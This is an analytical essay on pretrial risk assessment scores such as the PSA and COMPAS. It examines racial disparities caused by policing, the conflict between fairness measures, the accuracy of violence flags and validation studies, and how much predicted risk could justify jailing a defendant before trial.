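Police make more than 800,000 drug arrests a year, over 85 percent of them for possession alone, according to FBI figures cited in *Drug Arrests*, a page from the Drug Policy Alliance, which campaigns against criminal penalties for drug possession. Black people make up 30 percent of those arrested and 14 percent of the population. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug arrests stayed high even as imprisonment fell from 2009 to 2019* (2022) found that the gap had narrowed, with drug arrests of Black people falling by 37 percent over that decade. Convictions from the earlier years can still add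 points to a score today.

A study of speeding used the movement of mobile phones to measure how fast people actually drove. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, it found that police wrote tickets at different rates in different neighborhoods even after it adjusted for actual speeding. The study covers tickets rather than arrests, but few other offenses can be measured so independently of the police.

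Nobody has a comparable count of loitering or disorderly conduct, so the best evidence on low-level enforcement comes from Justice Department investigations of particular cities. According to Mayson, investigators found racial gaps in stops and arrests in Baltimore and Ferguson, Missouri, that crime rates could not explain. She also calculates that in 2017 the national arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor violations and drunkenness. Because these rates measure arrests per person rather than per offense committed, they can't show how much of the gap comes from policing.

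For serious violence, by contrast, the Black share of people arrested is close to the Black share of offenders described by victims. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, compared arrests with a federal survey that asks crime victims to describe the offender. In rapes and sexual assaults, robberies and aggravated assaults, victims identified 35.9 percent of offenders as Black, and 36.1 percent of those arrested were Black. Victims identified 43.8 percent of offenders as white, and 38.7 percent of those arrested were white, a difference that was not statistically significant.

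The match was worse for Hispanic people, who made up 15.5 percent of the offenders victims described and 21.4 percent of arrestees. Victims don't always know an attacker's ethnicity, which may explain part of the gap.

Even when national totals are similar, the chance of being caught can differ between groups. Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent offenses that police recorded in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, and the gaps were widest for robbery and assault.

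| Offense | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

Most of the difference was between places. Memphis police made an arrest in 26 percent of recorded simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders in those assaults were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

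Memphis and Nashville resemble Eastside and Westside, except that Memphis, the city with more Black offenders, had fewer arrests per crime. Fogliato and his coauthors suggest that police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. A score built on Tennessee arrests for assault would understate the risk posed by people in Memphis.

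Past policing can raise or lower scores. The PSA's rearrest score forecasts a new arrest for any offense, so an arrest for drug possession counts as much as one for robbery. That makes it more vulnerable to unequal enforcement than the violence flag, which forecasts only arrests for violent offenses.

### Would different data solve the problem?

One proposal is to count convictions and ignore arrests, which would exclude cases that prosecutors dropped or courts dismissed. The PSA already does this, except for current and pending charges. But a conviction usually begins with an arrest, so heavier policing still produces longer records. Jail before trial also leads to more guilty pleas, so a past conviction may partly reflect an earlier bail decision.

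Some developers search for inputs that predict equally well across racial groups and discard the rest. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tried this for a sentencing instrument, replacing past arrests with convictions because arrests predicted so differently for Black and white people. The change made the formula less accurate overall. Mayson also cites studies of two other data sets in which past misdemeanor convictions were less predictive of a serious new arrest for people of color. Testing inputs this way is only as reliable as the measure of the outcome, which is usually rearrest.

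Predicting only arrests for violent crimes would reduce the distortion from drug and low-level enforcement. Mayson has argued for this, but such arrests are uncommon and therefore harder to predict. Pennsylvania's commission concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to give judges the scores. Arrest rates also vary by type of violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues warn that an instrument may underestimate the risk that a sex offender will commit another crime, because few recorded rapes lead to an arrest.

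Another option is to predict only whether people will come to court. Courts record who appears, so the outcome doesn't depend on police catching anyone. But the inputs could still reflect past policing, and the selective labels problem remains, because no one can observe whether jailed defendants would have appeared if released.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, show how much that problem can matter. They trained machine-learning models on Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020, using a set of about 90,700. Only 0.01 percent of people denied bail missed court. The researchers tried five ways of handling defendants whose detention had settled the outcome:

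- Assume that all of them would have come to court.
- Assume that none of them would have.
- Leave them out.
- Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them.
- Give them the outcomes of the most similar released people.

The choice changed the predictions, sometimes more than switching to a different kind of model did. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can verify. The second method is especially troubling because it treats a judge's past decision to jail someone as evidence that similar people are unreliable. The detained group includes people who had not paid their bail, so the formula could also learn to treat signs of poverty as evidence that someone will flee.

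Researchers could also try to correct the arrest data. This is easy in the invented county if they know what share of offenders police catch in each area. Dividing Eastside's 6 percent arrest rate by 0.3 and Westside's 12 percent by 0.6 gives the true offending rate of 20 percent for both.

Mayson points out that the size of the distortion is rarely known. The national database that Fogliato and colleagues used contains only offenses that police know about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The database also does not identify offenders across incidents, so researchers can't follow one person's offending over time. A single discount for all rearrests of Black defendants might make the drug figures more accurate but the robbery figures less accurate.

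More recently, researchers have tried to account for unobserved behavior in their statistical models. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) starts from an example in which behavior and neighborhood determine arrests, but researchers can observe only neighborhood and arrests. Researchers can use such a model to make their assumptions explicit, but they can't tell from arrest data alone whether those assumptions are right.

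Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, defend a different correction, which constrains a formula to treat racial groups more equally. Critics object that such constraints make predictions less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the lost accuracy is in predicting rearrest, a flawed measure of crime. The invented county supports their point, because giving everyone the same score would lower the AUC for rearrest from 0.59 to 0.5 but lose no information about crime. If Westside really had twice as much crime, though, the same change would discard a true difference. Their COMPAS data record rearrests, not crimes, so they don't show which situation applies.

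### Is a judge's forecast any better?

Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself. Anyone making a forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past unless something intervenes. She compares prediction to a mirror. If an event happened more often to Black people in the past, an accurate method will forecast it more often for them. She writes that to reject the formula and keep the judge's forecast is "to discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one." A judge who reads a defendant's record relies on the same convictions and pending charges that the formula uses, along with whatever the judge remembers or assumes.

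She distinguishes two reasons the past may look unequal. Police may have arrested one group more often for the same conduct, or the groups may have offended at different rates. If unequal arrests distort the data and nobody can correct the distortion, she thinks neither a formula nor a judge should use that data to justify jail. If the difference in offending is real, she attributes it to segregation and deprivation, not to any innate tendency. In that case, she argues, changing the formula would hide the difference without removing it, and courts should respond to risk with support where they can.

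Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the idea that formulas merely reflect bias. Using ProPublica's COMPAS records, they compared Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics. They estimate that being Black raised the risk score by 12 to 19 percent, and that common statistical models made the bias in the data worse. The comparison depends on the records capturing every other relevant difference. They also write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Beck's victim survey provides such evidence for serious violence, though not for crime in general. Still, if a model can magnify a disparity, replacing a judge with a formula may widen the disparity as well as make it easier to see.

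Other critics accept that judges are biased too, but argue that a formula spreads the bias and makes it look legitimate. A badly chosen weight in the PSA affects defendants everywhere the tool is used, not just those in one judge's courtroom. Rick Jones of NACDL made the point about legitimacy in 2018. Mayson concedes that algorithms have a "scientific aura", can do damage on a larger scale, and may be hard to change once courts depend on them.

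A formula's errors are at least easier to find and remove, as Pennsylvania's commission showed with past arrests. The worry that scores carry false authority is also weaker if judges often ignore them, as they did in the Utah trial. But a recommendation can shield judges from blame, as Kentucky's seems to have done.

Mayson also treats the formula and the judge as alternatives, while most courts use both. She warns that adding a score to a judge's assessment is likely to compound the racial disparities of each. A past conviction that resulted partly from heavy policing may raise the defendant's score, then count again when the judge reads the record.

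## Can a score treat racial groups equally?

Two common tests of racial fairness conflict. The first requires that people with the same score have the same failure rate in every racial group. The second requires that people who would stay out of trouble have the same chance of being labeled high-risk in every group. When rearrest rates differ between groups, no realistic score can fully pass both tests. Most pretrial instruments come close to passing the first, and researchers seldom report results for the second.

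### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in May 2016, when ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly for pretrial release. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opened with two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, had picked up a child's bicycle and scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary.

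To look for a pattern beyond these two cases, the reporters compared 7,214 people's scores with their records over the next two years. They counted any score of 5 or more, which the vendor calls medium or high, as higher risk. The table uses counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, among people labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
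| New arrest, among people labeled low risk | 35% | 29% |
| Higher-risk label, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasized the last two rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label, while white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely to have a low-risk label. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that defendants with a higher-risk label were rearrested at nearly the same rate in both groups, as the first row shows. Other researchers checked the scores themselves and found them well calibrated by race. Both sides had calculated correctly, but ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were rearrested, and Northpointe grouped them by label.

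*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that there was a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of records only if they had no new arrest. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and inflated the figures in the first two rows of the table. It hardly affected the last two rows, because each covers only people with a new arrest or only people without one.

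The gap widened when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, although critics had called the original cutoff too low. At the higher cutoff, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high risk. The two-year follow-up is a more serious limitation for bail, because most cases end sooner. ProPublica also didn't test the separate COMPAS score for missed court dates.

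### The conflict in round numbers

Suppose an instrument labels each defendant high or low risk. In both group A and group B, 50 percent of people labeled high risk are arrested again, as are 10 percent of people labeled low risk. The only difference is that more of group A is labeled high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High label | 500 | 250 |
| High label, new arrest | 250 | 125 |
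| High label, no new arrest | 250 | 125 |
| Low label | 500 | 750 |
| Low label, new arrest | 50 | 75 |
| Low label, no new arrest | 450 | 675 |
| Overall rearrest rate | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700 (35.7%) | 125 of 800 (15.6%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 300 (16.7%) | 75 of 200 (37.5%) |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, but among people who would stay out of trouble, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk label.

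A court could equalize the false positive rates by moving about 281 of the 500 people with high labels in group A to the low category. It would have to pick them at random, because nobody knows in advance which half of the 500 will have a new arrest. About 219 people would keep a high label, and about 109 of them would have no new arrest, for a false positive rate of 15.6 percent (109 of 700). But 24 percent of people with a low label in group A would then be rearrested, compared with 10 percent in group B, so a judge would have a reason to read the same label differently by race. The false negative rate in group A would also rise from 16.7 to 63.5 percent.

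A county could also lower its false positive rate for Black defendants without treating anyone better, by arresting more Black people at low risk of rearrest. Suppose police arrested another 1,000 people from group A on trivial charges, and all of them got low labels and had the usual 10 percent rearrest rate. Group A would then have 1,600 people with no new arrest instead of 700. The same 250 people would still have high labels they didn't deserve, but they would make up 15.6 percent of that total, the same rate as in group B.

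### Why no formula escapes it

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that the conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that holds for any instrument with a high and a low label:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's overall rearrest rate, and PPV is the rearrest rate among people labeled high risk. For group A, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.7 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.833, or 0.357. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the ProPublica data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, so once the higher-risk label meant the same rearrest rate for both groups, at least one of their error rates had to differ.

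Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will have a new arrest get the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not have one get the same average score in both groups.

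All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same overall rate. A score can come close to meeting all three only when one of those exceptions nearly applies. The result also applies to people's risk estimates, so replacing the formula with a judge's forecast doesn't avoid the conflict.

No pretrial instrument comes close to predicting perfectly, but some groups do have equal rates of the outcome being predicted. In Kentucky, men and women missed court at the same rate, and a 2023 study of the PSA found equal error rates for them on five measures, according to NAPSA. Equal outcome rates make such results possible but don't guarantee them, since a badly designed formula can still be unfair.

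How much a gap in false positive rates matters depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended are penalized more, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. If each higher-risk label in Broward County had meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would have served 13.5 extra days on average, and white defendants 7. If the label had instead brought free transportation to court, the same gap would have given Black defendants more help.

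### What "race-neutral" meant in 2017

When the national defense groups endorsed risk scores in 2017, they relied on the claim that the PSA was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants in Kentucky failed at nearly the same rate at each risk level. The Arnold Foundation, which funded the PSA, had been describing it as neutral for years. ABA Journal's *National Pulse* reports that the foundation's assessment of the first six months in Kentucky found it neutral by race and gender. Six months is a short test. *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) also reported a drop of nearly 15 percent in crime by released defendants, but after 12 months the state's pretrial agency reported more new crimes and more missed court dates.

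If the calibration claim is right, a rearrest score of 4 means the same thing for a Black defendant as for any other defendant. This matters because a score that overstated Black defendants' risk would give judges a false reason to jail them.

But calibration is a weak guarantee. In the invented example, a score of "30 percent" for everyone in group A and "20 percent" for everyone in group B would be perfectly calibrated, even though people's scores would depend only on their group. The Kentucky claim therefore doesn't establish how many more Black defendants get high scores, how the errors are distributed, whether equal rearrest rates reflect equal conduct, or how judges use the scores. On that last point, *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* reviewed studies of scores in use and found no overall sign of harsher treatment for minority defendants, but it rated most of the studies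 as weak.

A later Kentucky study, also funded by the Arnold Foundation, confirmed the claim for rearrest but not for missed court dates. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports that the PSA gave Black defendants lower failure-to-appear scores than white defendants who missed court equally often. This error favored Black defendants, the opposite of what critics had feared.

### Validation by race

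Desmarais and colleagues point out that discussions of bias often conflate three questions: whether Black people get higher scores, whether they have higher recorded rates of offending, and whether their scores are too high for those rates. Validation studies mainly address the third. In a review of 11 studies, Desmarais and colleagues found that accuracy was generally similar across racial groups where researchers could check it. In three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of color, though still fair to good by the field's standards.

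Local studies since then have mostly been favorable, with some exceptions.

| Place and instrument | New arrests | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, PSA (2020) | Similar for Black and white defendants | Scores relatively low for Black defendants |
| Harris County, Texas, PSA (2020) | Similar for Black and white defendants | Differences small or inconsistent |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, own instrument (2020) | Well calibrated | Signs of miscalibration by race |
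| San Francisco, PSA (2021) | Calibrated, except the violence flag | Not calibrated by race or ethnicity |
| Fulton County, Georgia, and Pierce and Thurston counties, Washington, PSA (2023) | No racial bias found | No racial bias found |

Most of the problems in the table concern missed court dates. The good results for new arrests are less reassuring than they look, because this test can't detect the effects of biased policing.

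A finding of no significant difference also doesn't prove that none exists. In Thurston County, 4.2 percent of the 3,066 people released, or about 129, had a new violent arrest. With so few cases, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate racial difference in the violence score. In Kane County, Illinois, some measures favored Black defendants and others white defendants, and the researchers could not confirm that the PSA was equally valid for both. In McLean County they found only "weak evidence" that it was.

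The Fulton County study shows how the two tests can give different results. The researchers found no sign that the scores overstated risk for people of color, but non-white defendants had significantly higher rates of rearrest and missed court dates. Because those rates differ and the AUC is about 0.65, the error rates almost certainly differ by race too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that validation studies mostly test whether a prediction is equally reliable for each group, and that more attention to error rates might have led to less favorable conclusions.

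Summaries of studies can also understate racial differences. NAPSA's table has "No" under racial bias or disparities for the Kentucky study and a Virginia study, but NAPSA's text describes racial differences in how well both instruments predicted.

### What would a correction cost?

Fixing a miscalibrated score can make it more accurate. Researchers found in 2023 that Minnesota's instrument predicted less well for Black and Native American defendants and might misstate their risk. A committee compared three revised models and chose one that predicted better than the old instrument and showed no racial bias. Allegheny County also largely fixed the problem by revising its failure-to-appear score.

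Equalizing error rates, or the share of each group labeled high risk, usually reduces accuracy when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who argue that critics overstate this loss, measured it with the COMPAS data. They trained an ordinary model, then constrained it to label similar shares of Black people and everyone else as high risk. The most constrained version lost 31 percent of its accuracy for Black people and 4.5 percent for others. These figures seem to measure agreement with COMPAS's own labels rather than with actual rearrests, because the researchers then checked for new arrests in separate records.

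Compared with those records, the number of Black people wrongly labeled high risk fell from 63 to 2, while the number wrongly labeled low risk rose from 107 to 250. For everyone else, wrong high-risk labels fell from 27 to 1 and wrong low-risk labels rose from 124 to 171. (The article appears to swap the terms "false positive" and "false negative", since it explains the drop as sparing low-risk people a high-risk label.) Altogether, 87 fewer people were wrongly labeled high risk, and 190 more people who were later arrested were labeled low risk. Requiring equal error rates instead gave similar results.

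Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that we can't assume all of those 190 people are dangerous, since a new arrest may not mean a serious crime. They also cite research showing that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller racial gaps than others. That is a good reason to make developers search for a model with smaller gaps before a court adopts one, but the impossibility results would still apply to any model they find.

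Their point about arrests also weakens the case for their own remedy. If rearrest is a poor measure of crime, error rates based on rearrest are poor measures too, and equalizing them may not ensure equal treatment for people who behave alike. Some of the 190 arrests surely reflect serious crimes, but nobody knows how many.

A fairer formula could be less accurate than the best available one and still improve on judges' current decisions. In the New York simulation by Kleinberg and his colleagues, the algorithm could achieve its gains over judges while reducing racial disparities.

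### The legal obstacle

The most direct way to equalize error rates is to set a different cutoff for each race, so that a Black defendant needs a higher score than a white defendant to be labeled high risk. That would probably be unconstitutional. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, courts apply strict scrutiny when a government treats individuals differently by race, which means the government must show that the treatment is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied this test in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious college admissions. A white defendant jailed with a score for which a Black defendant would have been released would have a strong equal protection claim.

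The same obstacle applies to correcting for past policing. If three arrests are a weaker sign of risk for a Black man than for a white man in New Orleans, as Mayson observed, a formula could account for that directly only by using race.

Courts are somewhat more tolerant of distinctions by sex than by race, and risk scores sometimes clearly need them. In Broward County, 47.5 percent of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it.

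Developers have more freedom to use race when they test a formula than when they score a defendant. They can check results by race, drop or reweight the facts that contribute to disparities, and then apply one rule to everyone, as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did when it replaced past arrests with convictions. This is legally safer than using race in the score itself, though a challenger could still argue that the developers chose the weights for a racial purpose.

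## What does "high risk" mean, and can it justify detention?

A "high risk" label means that people with similar scores have missed court or been rearrested more often than other defendants, though most of them may have done neither. About nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag, for example, are not arrested for a violent crime while on release. A court that relies on the label to detain someone must therefore decide how much risk justifies detention, which no formula can determine.

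### What people with top scores went on to do

Some of the most recent figures come from *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), which examined 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. Among people with the top failure-to-appear score of 6, 48.5 percent came to court, compared with 90 percent of those with a score of 1. Among people with the top rearrest score, 59.6 percent had no new arrest or charge, compared with 92 percent of those with the lowest score. The true success rates may be somewhat lower, because the study lists only 83 percent of the sample as released before trial, and people in jail have little chance to miss court or be rearrested.

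The same score can mean quite a different level of risk in another state. Among people charged in New Jersey in 2023 who had a rearrest score of 6 and were released, 66.2 percent faced a new charge. A judge there, unlike one in New Mexico, could say that a new charge was more likely than not.

No published result for violence comes close to that level. The table shows what share of people with and without the PSA's flag were arrested for a violent crime while on release.

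| Place | With flag | Without flag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, first six months | 8.6% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Data used to build the PSA | 8% | 2% | 4 |
| Harris County, Texas | 10.2% | 3.6% | 3 |
| New Mexico, two districts | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3 |

The Kentucky row comes from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment-Court* (2014), which emphasized that flagged defendants were "17 times more likely" to be arrested for violence. That figure is correct, but 91.4 percent of flagged defendants were not arrested for violence. The Harris County figures come from a summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research and cover misdemeanors as well as felonies, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

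The flag also misses most people who are later charged with or arrested for a violent crime. In New Mexico, roughly 176 flagged people and 446 unflagged people had a new violent charge or arrest. The unflagged total was higher because that group was nearly seven times as large. The flag's AUC was 0.584. Severson and colleagues recommended giving judges more information about how uncertain its predictions are.

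Whether a high score appears to recommend detention depends partly on wording. Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, used to label the riskiest boxes in its decision framework "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". In April 2023 the courts changed the label to "PML 4", the highest pretrial monitoring level, because they had not intended the PSA to recommend detention. The scores and supervision levels stayed the same, but prosecutors could no longer point to the word "detain" on the sheet. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 cases in which the person was released, and found that 3,979 of them fell in the boxes that had carried the old label.

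### Why most flags for violence are wrong

Suppose a court releases 10,000 people, and 2 percent of them would commit a violent crime before trial. Suppose also that a risk score flags 40 percent of that group and wrongly flags 8 percent of everyone else.

| | Would be violent | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 784 | 864 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,016 | 9,136 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

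Of the 864 flagged people, 80 would be violent, or about 9 percent, compared with 1.3 percent of unflagged people. The flag is therefore informative, but there are 49 nonviolent people for every violent one, so even a small error rate among the nonviolent produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. If the court jailed everyone with a flag, it would hold 784 people who would not have been violent and still release 120 of the 200 violent people.

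### The researchers' letter and the reply

In July 2019, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed a statement against using risk scores to reduce pretrial jail populations. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, it went to officials in California, Los Angeles and Missouri. An Illinois court commission had received the statement on June 30, with 18 signatures, under the title *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues, 2019).

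The researchers argued that instruments measure the wrong things. Judges must consider serious harm and flight, but Colorado's instrument counted any new criminal filing as a public safety failure, including filings from traffic stops. The researchers also argued that violence before trial is too rare to predict for individuals, noting that 92 percent of flagged people in the PSA's development data were not arrested for violence. They wrote that an instrument built to be as accurate as possible would predict that nobody would be violent.

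That last point is true only if accuracy means the share of correct predictions, which is a misleading measure for rare outcomes. The researchers' argument about labels was better supported. They cited an experiment on decisions about sexually violent predators, in which participants guessed that people labeled "moderate-high" risk reoffend at more than twice the true rate. A judge who sees only a flag could also overestimate the risk.

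They also claimed that instruments can't distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. They cited research suggesting that a model can place an individual's risk only within a very wide range, such as 20 to 60 percent, so almost everyone's ranges overlap. But instruments can clearly separate groups, even though nobody can tell which of the flagged people will be violent. In New Mexico, the nonviolence rate, within the margin of error, was 85.6 to 89.1 percent for flagged people and 94.9 to 95.7 percent for everyone else.

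Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*, two days after three of the signers made their case in a newspaper. They argued that the instruments estimate relative rather than absolute risk. Forecasts over a short period are very uncertain, they wrote, but a model can rank people with more confidence, and researchers judge instruments by that ranking. They also corrected the letter's claim that most instruments are proprietary.

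The reply answers the charge that scores are useless, but it doesn't show that they can justify jail. A ranking is enough to decide who should get help coming to court when there isn't enough help for everyone. Whether detention is justified depends on the absolute level of risk, and the highest-ranked person may still be unlikely to hurt anyone. In their later defense of scores, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin put the rate of violent rearrest at typically under 1 to 3 percent, and suggested that defense lawyers cite such findings to argue for release. They also said a score should never be the sole basis for a decision.

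### The likelihood ratio wall

How good would a flag have to be before most flagged people were truly violent? Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, answers with a standard formula from medical testing. It uses the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the share of violent people who get a flag divided by the share of nonviolent people who get one. In the invented court, this is 40 percent divided by 8 percent, or 5. If π is the share of all released people who would be violent, then:

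Share of flagged people who would be violent = 1 / (1 + (1 − π)/π × 1/LR)

When the rate of violence, π, is 0.02, (1 − π)/π is 49. With a likelihood ratio (LR) of 5, the share is 1/(1 + 49/5), or about 9 percent, as before. For the share to reach half, the LR would have to be 49. The table gives the LR needed at other rates of violence.

| Share of released people who would be violent | LR needed for 25% of flags to be right | For 50% | For 75% |
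|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |

Pollanen estimates that current instruments have a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 2 to 6. In the Broward County data, the COMPAS label for high risk of violence had an LR of 4.3. The New Mexico figures imply an LR of about 2.4 for the PSA's flag. Kentucky's early results imply an LR of roughly 9, above Pollanen's range. But only about 1 percent of released people there were arrested for violence, so more than nine in ten flags were still wrong.

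Adjusting the stated probabilities to match observed rates can't solve the problem, because it leaves people ranked in the same order. A stricter cutoff could raise the likelihood ratio, but it would flag very few people and miss most of the violent ones. The formula also applies to a judge's intuition. A judge may do better in a particular case, but only with stronger evidence than a criminal record provides, such as a credible threat against a witness.

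The formula is a theorem, but applying it to bail requires several assumptions. Pollanen takes the rate of violence, 2 to 5 percent, from released people. If judges jail the most dangerous defendants, the rate among all defendants is higher. A higher rate lowers the likelihood ratio an instrument needs, so this makes the analysis less conservative, not more conservative as Pollanen says. Pollanen gives a better answer by showing that if the rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent, the required likelihood ratio is still about 16.

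The rates also count only arrests, and many violent crimes never lead to one. If 10 percent of released people actually committed a violent crime, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 9 to be right half the time, which is still above the estimated range. Rates of rearrest for any offense are often 20 to 30 percent, so the required ratio is much lower.

A second theorem, the "surveillance ceiling", concerns past policing. Pollanen imagines two groups in which 3 percent of people would be violent and the instrument counts ten possible marks on a person's record. Among nonviolent people, each mark appears 15 percent of the time in the lightly policed group and 35 percent of the time in the heavily policed one. Of the people flagged at the same cutoff, 64 percent in the first group would be violent, compared with 11 percent in the second. The result assumes that heavier policing adds marks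 only to the records of nonviolent people. If violent people in the heavily policed group also have somewhat more marks, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The size of the gap isn't a realistic estimate, because the flag in the lightly policed group has a likelihood ratio of 57, far higher than that of any real instrument.

Pollanen proposes that every report with a violence flag should state how often such flags are correct and how many flagged people a court would have to detain to prevent one violent offense. The invented court would have to detain about 11, assuming detention always prevents the offense.

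### How much risk is enough?

A legislature can use a formula to calculate that preventing one violent crime would mean jailing 11 people, but whether that is worth it depends on how bad the crime would be, how long people would stay in jail, and how much their liberty counts. According to Pollanen, Sandra Mayson showed in 2018 that the law has never settled what probability of future crime justifies detention.

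Some people reject detaining defendants for crimes they might commit, whatever the level of risk, as Justice Marshall did in his *Salerno* dissent. For them, even a perfectly accurate risk score would not justify detention. The difficulty with this view is that few people would want a court to release the rare defendant who openly promises to kill a witness.

Others argue that detention is justified if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it does to the person in jail. At a 9 percent risk of violent crime, the crime would have to be at least 11 times as bad as the detention to justify it. Megan Stevenson and Mayson, whose analysis Pollanen calls the most sustained on this question, concluded that the required risk is substantially higher than 50 percent. Critics object that this approach lets a court jail someone who would have harmed nobody, purely for other people's benefit.

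A third approach relies on the standard of proof, which in federal law is clear and convincing evidence. Federal judges in a survey Pollanen cites put this at about 75 percent certainty on average. The standard concerns how certain a judge must be that a defendant is dangerous, so it doesn't require the defendant to be 75 percent likely to commit a crime. A judge could be nearly certain that a defendant has a 10 percent chance of committing a violent crime, and would still have to decide whether 10 percent makes someone dangerous.

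Another objection to detention is that it treats people with the same risk differently. The state generally can't jail someone who has not been arrested on the grounds that their age and record give them a 9 percent risk of violence. If it may jail a defendant with the same risk, the arrest must justify the different treatment. Supporters of detention can reply that a court already has authority over someone police had good reason to arrest. That reply is stronger when the risk is flight, which would prevent the trial, than when it is an unrelated future crime.

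Some scholars object to basing an individual's detention on group statistics at all, though judges also draw on what they have seen other people do, usually with less data. Slobogin (2023), in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argues instead that the results of well-validated instruments should usually determine the outcome, because they are more likely to be accurate than judges. He also argues that this would significantly reduce detention. Someone would still have to choose the cutoff. If legislators allowed detention only when violence was more likely than not, the PSA's flag would not justify jailing anyone in the four places in the table above.

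### Would the intervention help?

A court has no reason to impose bail on even a very high-risk defendant if bail would not change the outcome. Imai and colleagues therefore propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which also reflect whether bail would prevent a rearrest, cause one or make no difference.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of rearrest if released without bail, so they get the same risk score. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10 percent but leave the second's at 30. Suppose also that each rearrest does 1 unit of harm and each use of cash bail does 0.1. For the first defendant, the expected harm is 0.3 without bail and 0.2 with it (0.1 from the remaining risk and 0.1 from the bail itself), so bail is better. For the second, it is 0.3 without bail and 0.4 with it, so release without bail is better.

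The framework can also include regret, an extra loss for imposing bail on someone who would have been fine without it. If that loss is 0.2, the first defendant's 70 percent chance of being fine without bail adds 0.14 to the expected loss from bail, bringing it to 0.34. Release then becomes the better choice for both defendants. The calculation makes the value judgment visible, but someone still has to choose the figures of 0.1 and 0.2.

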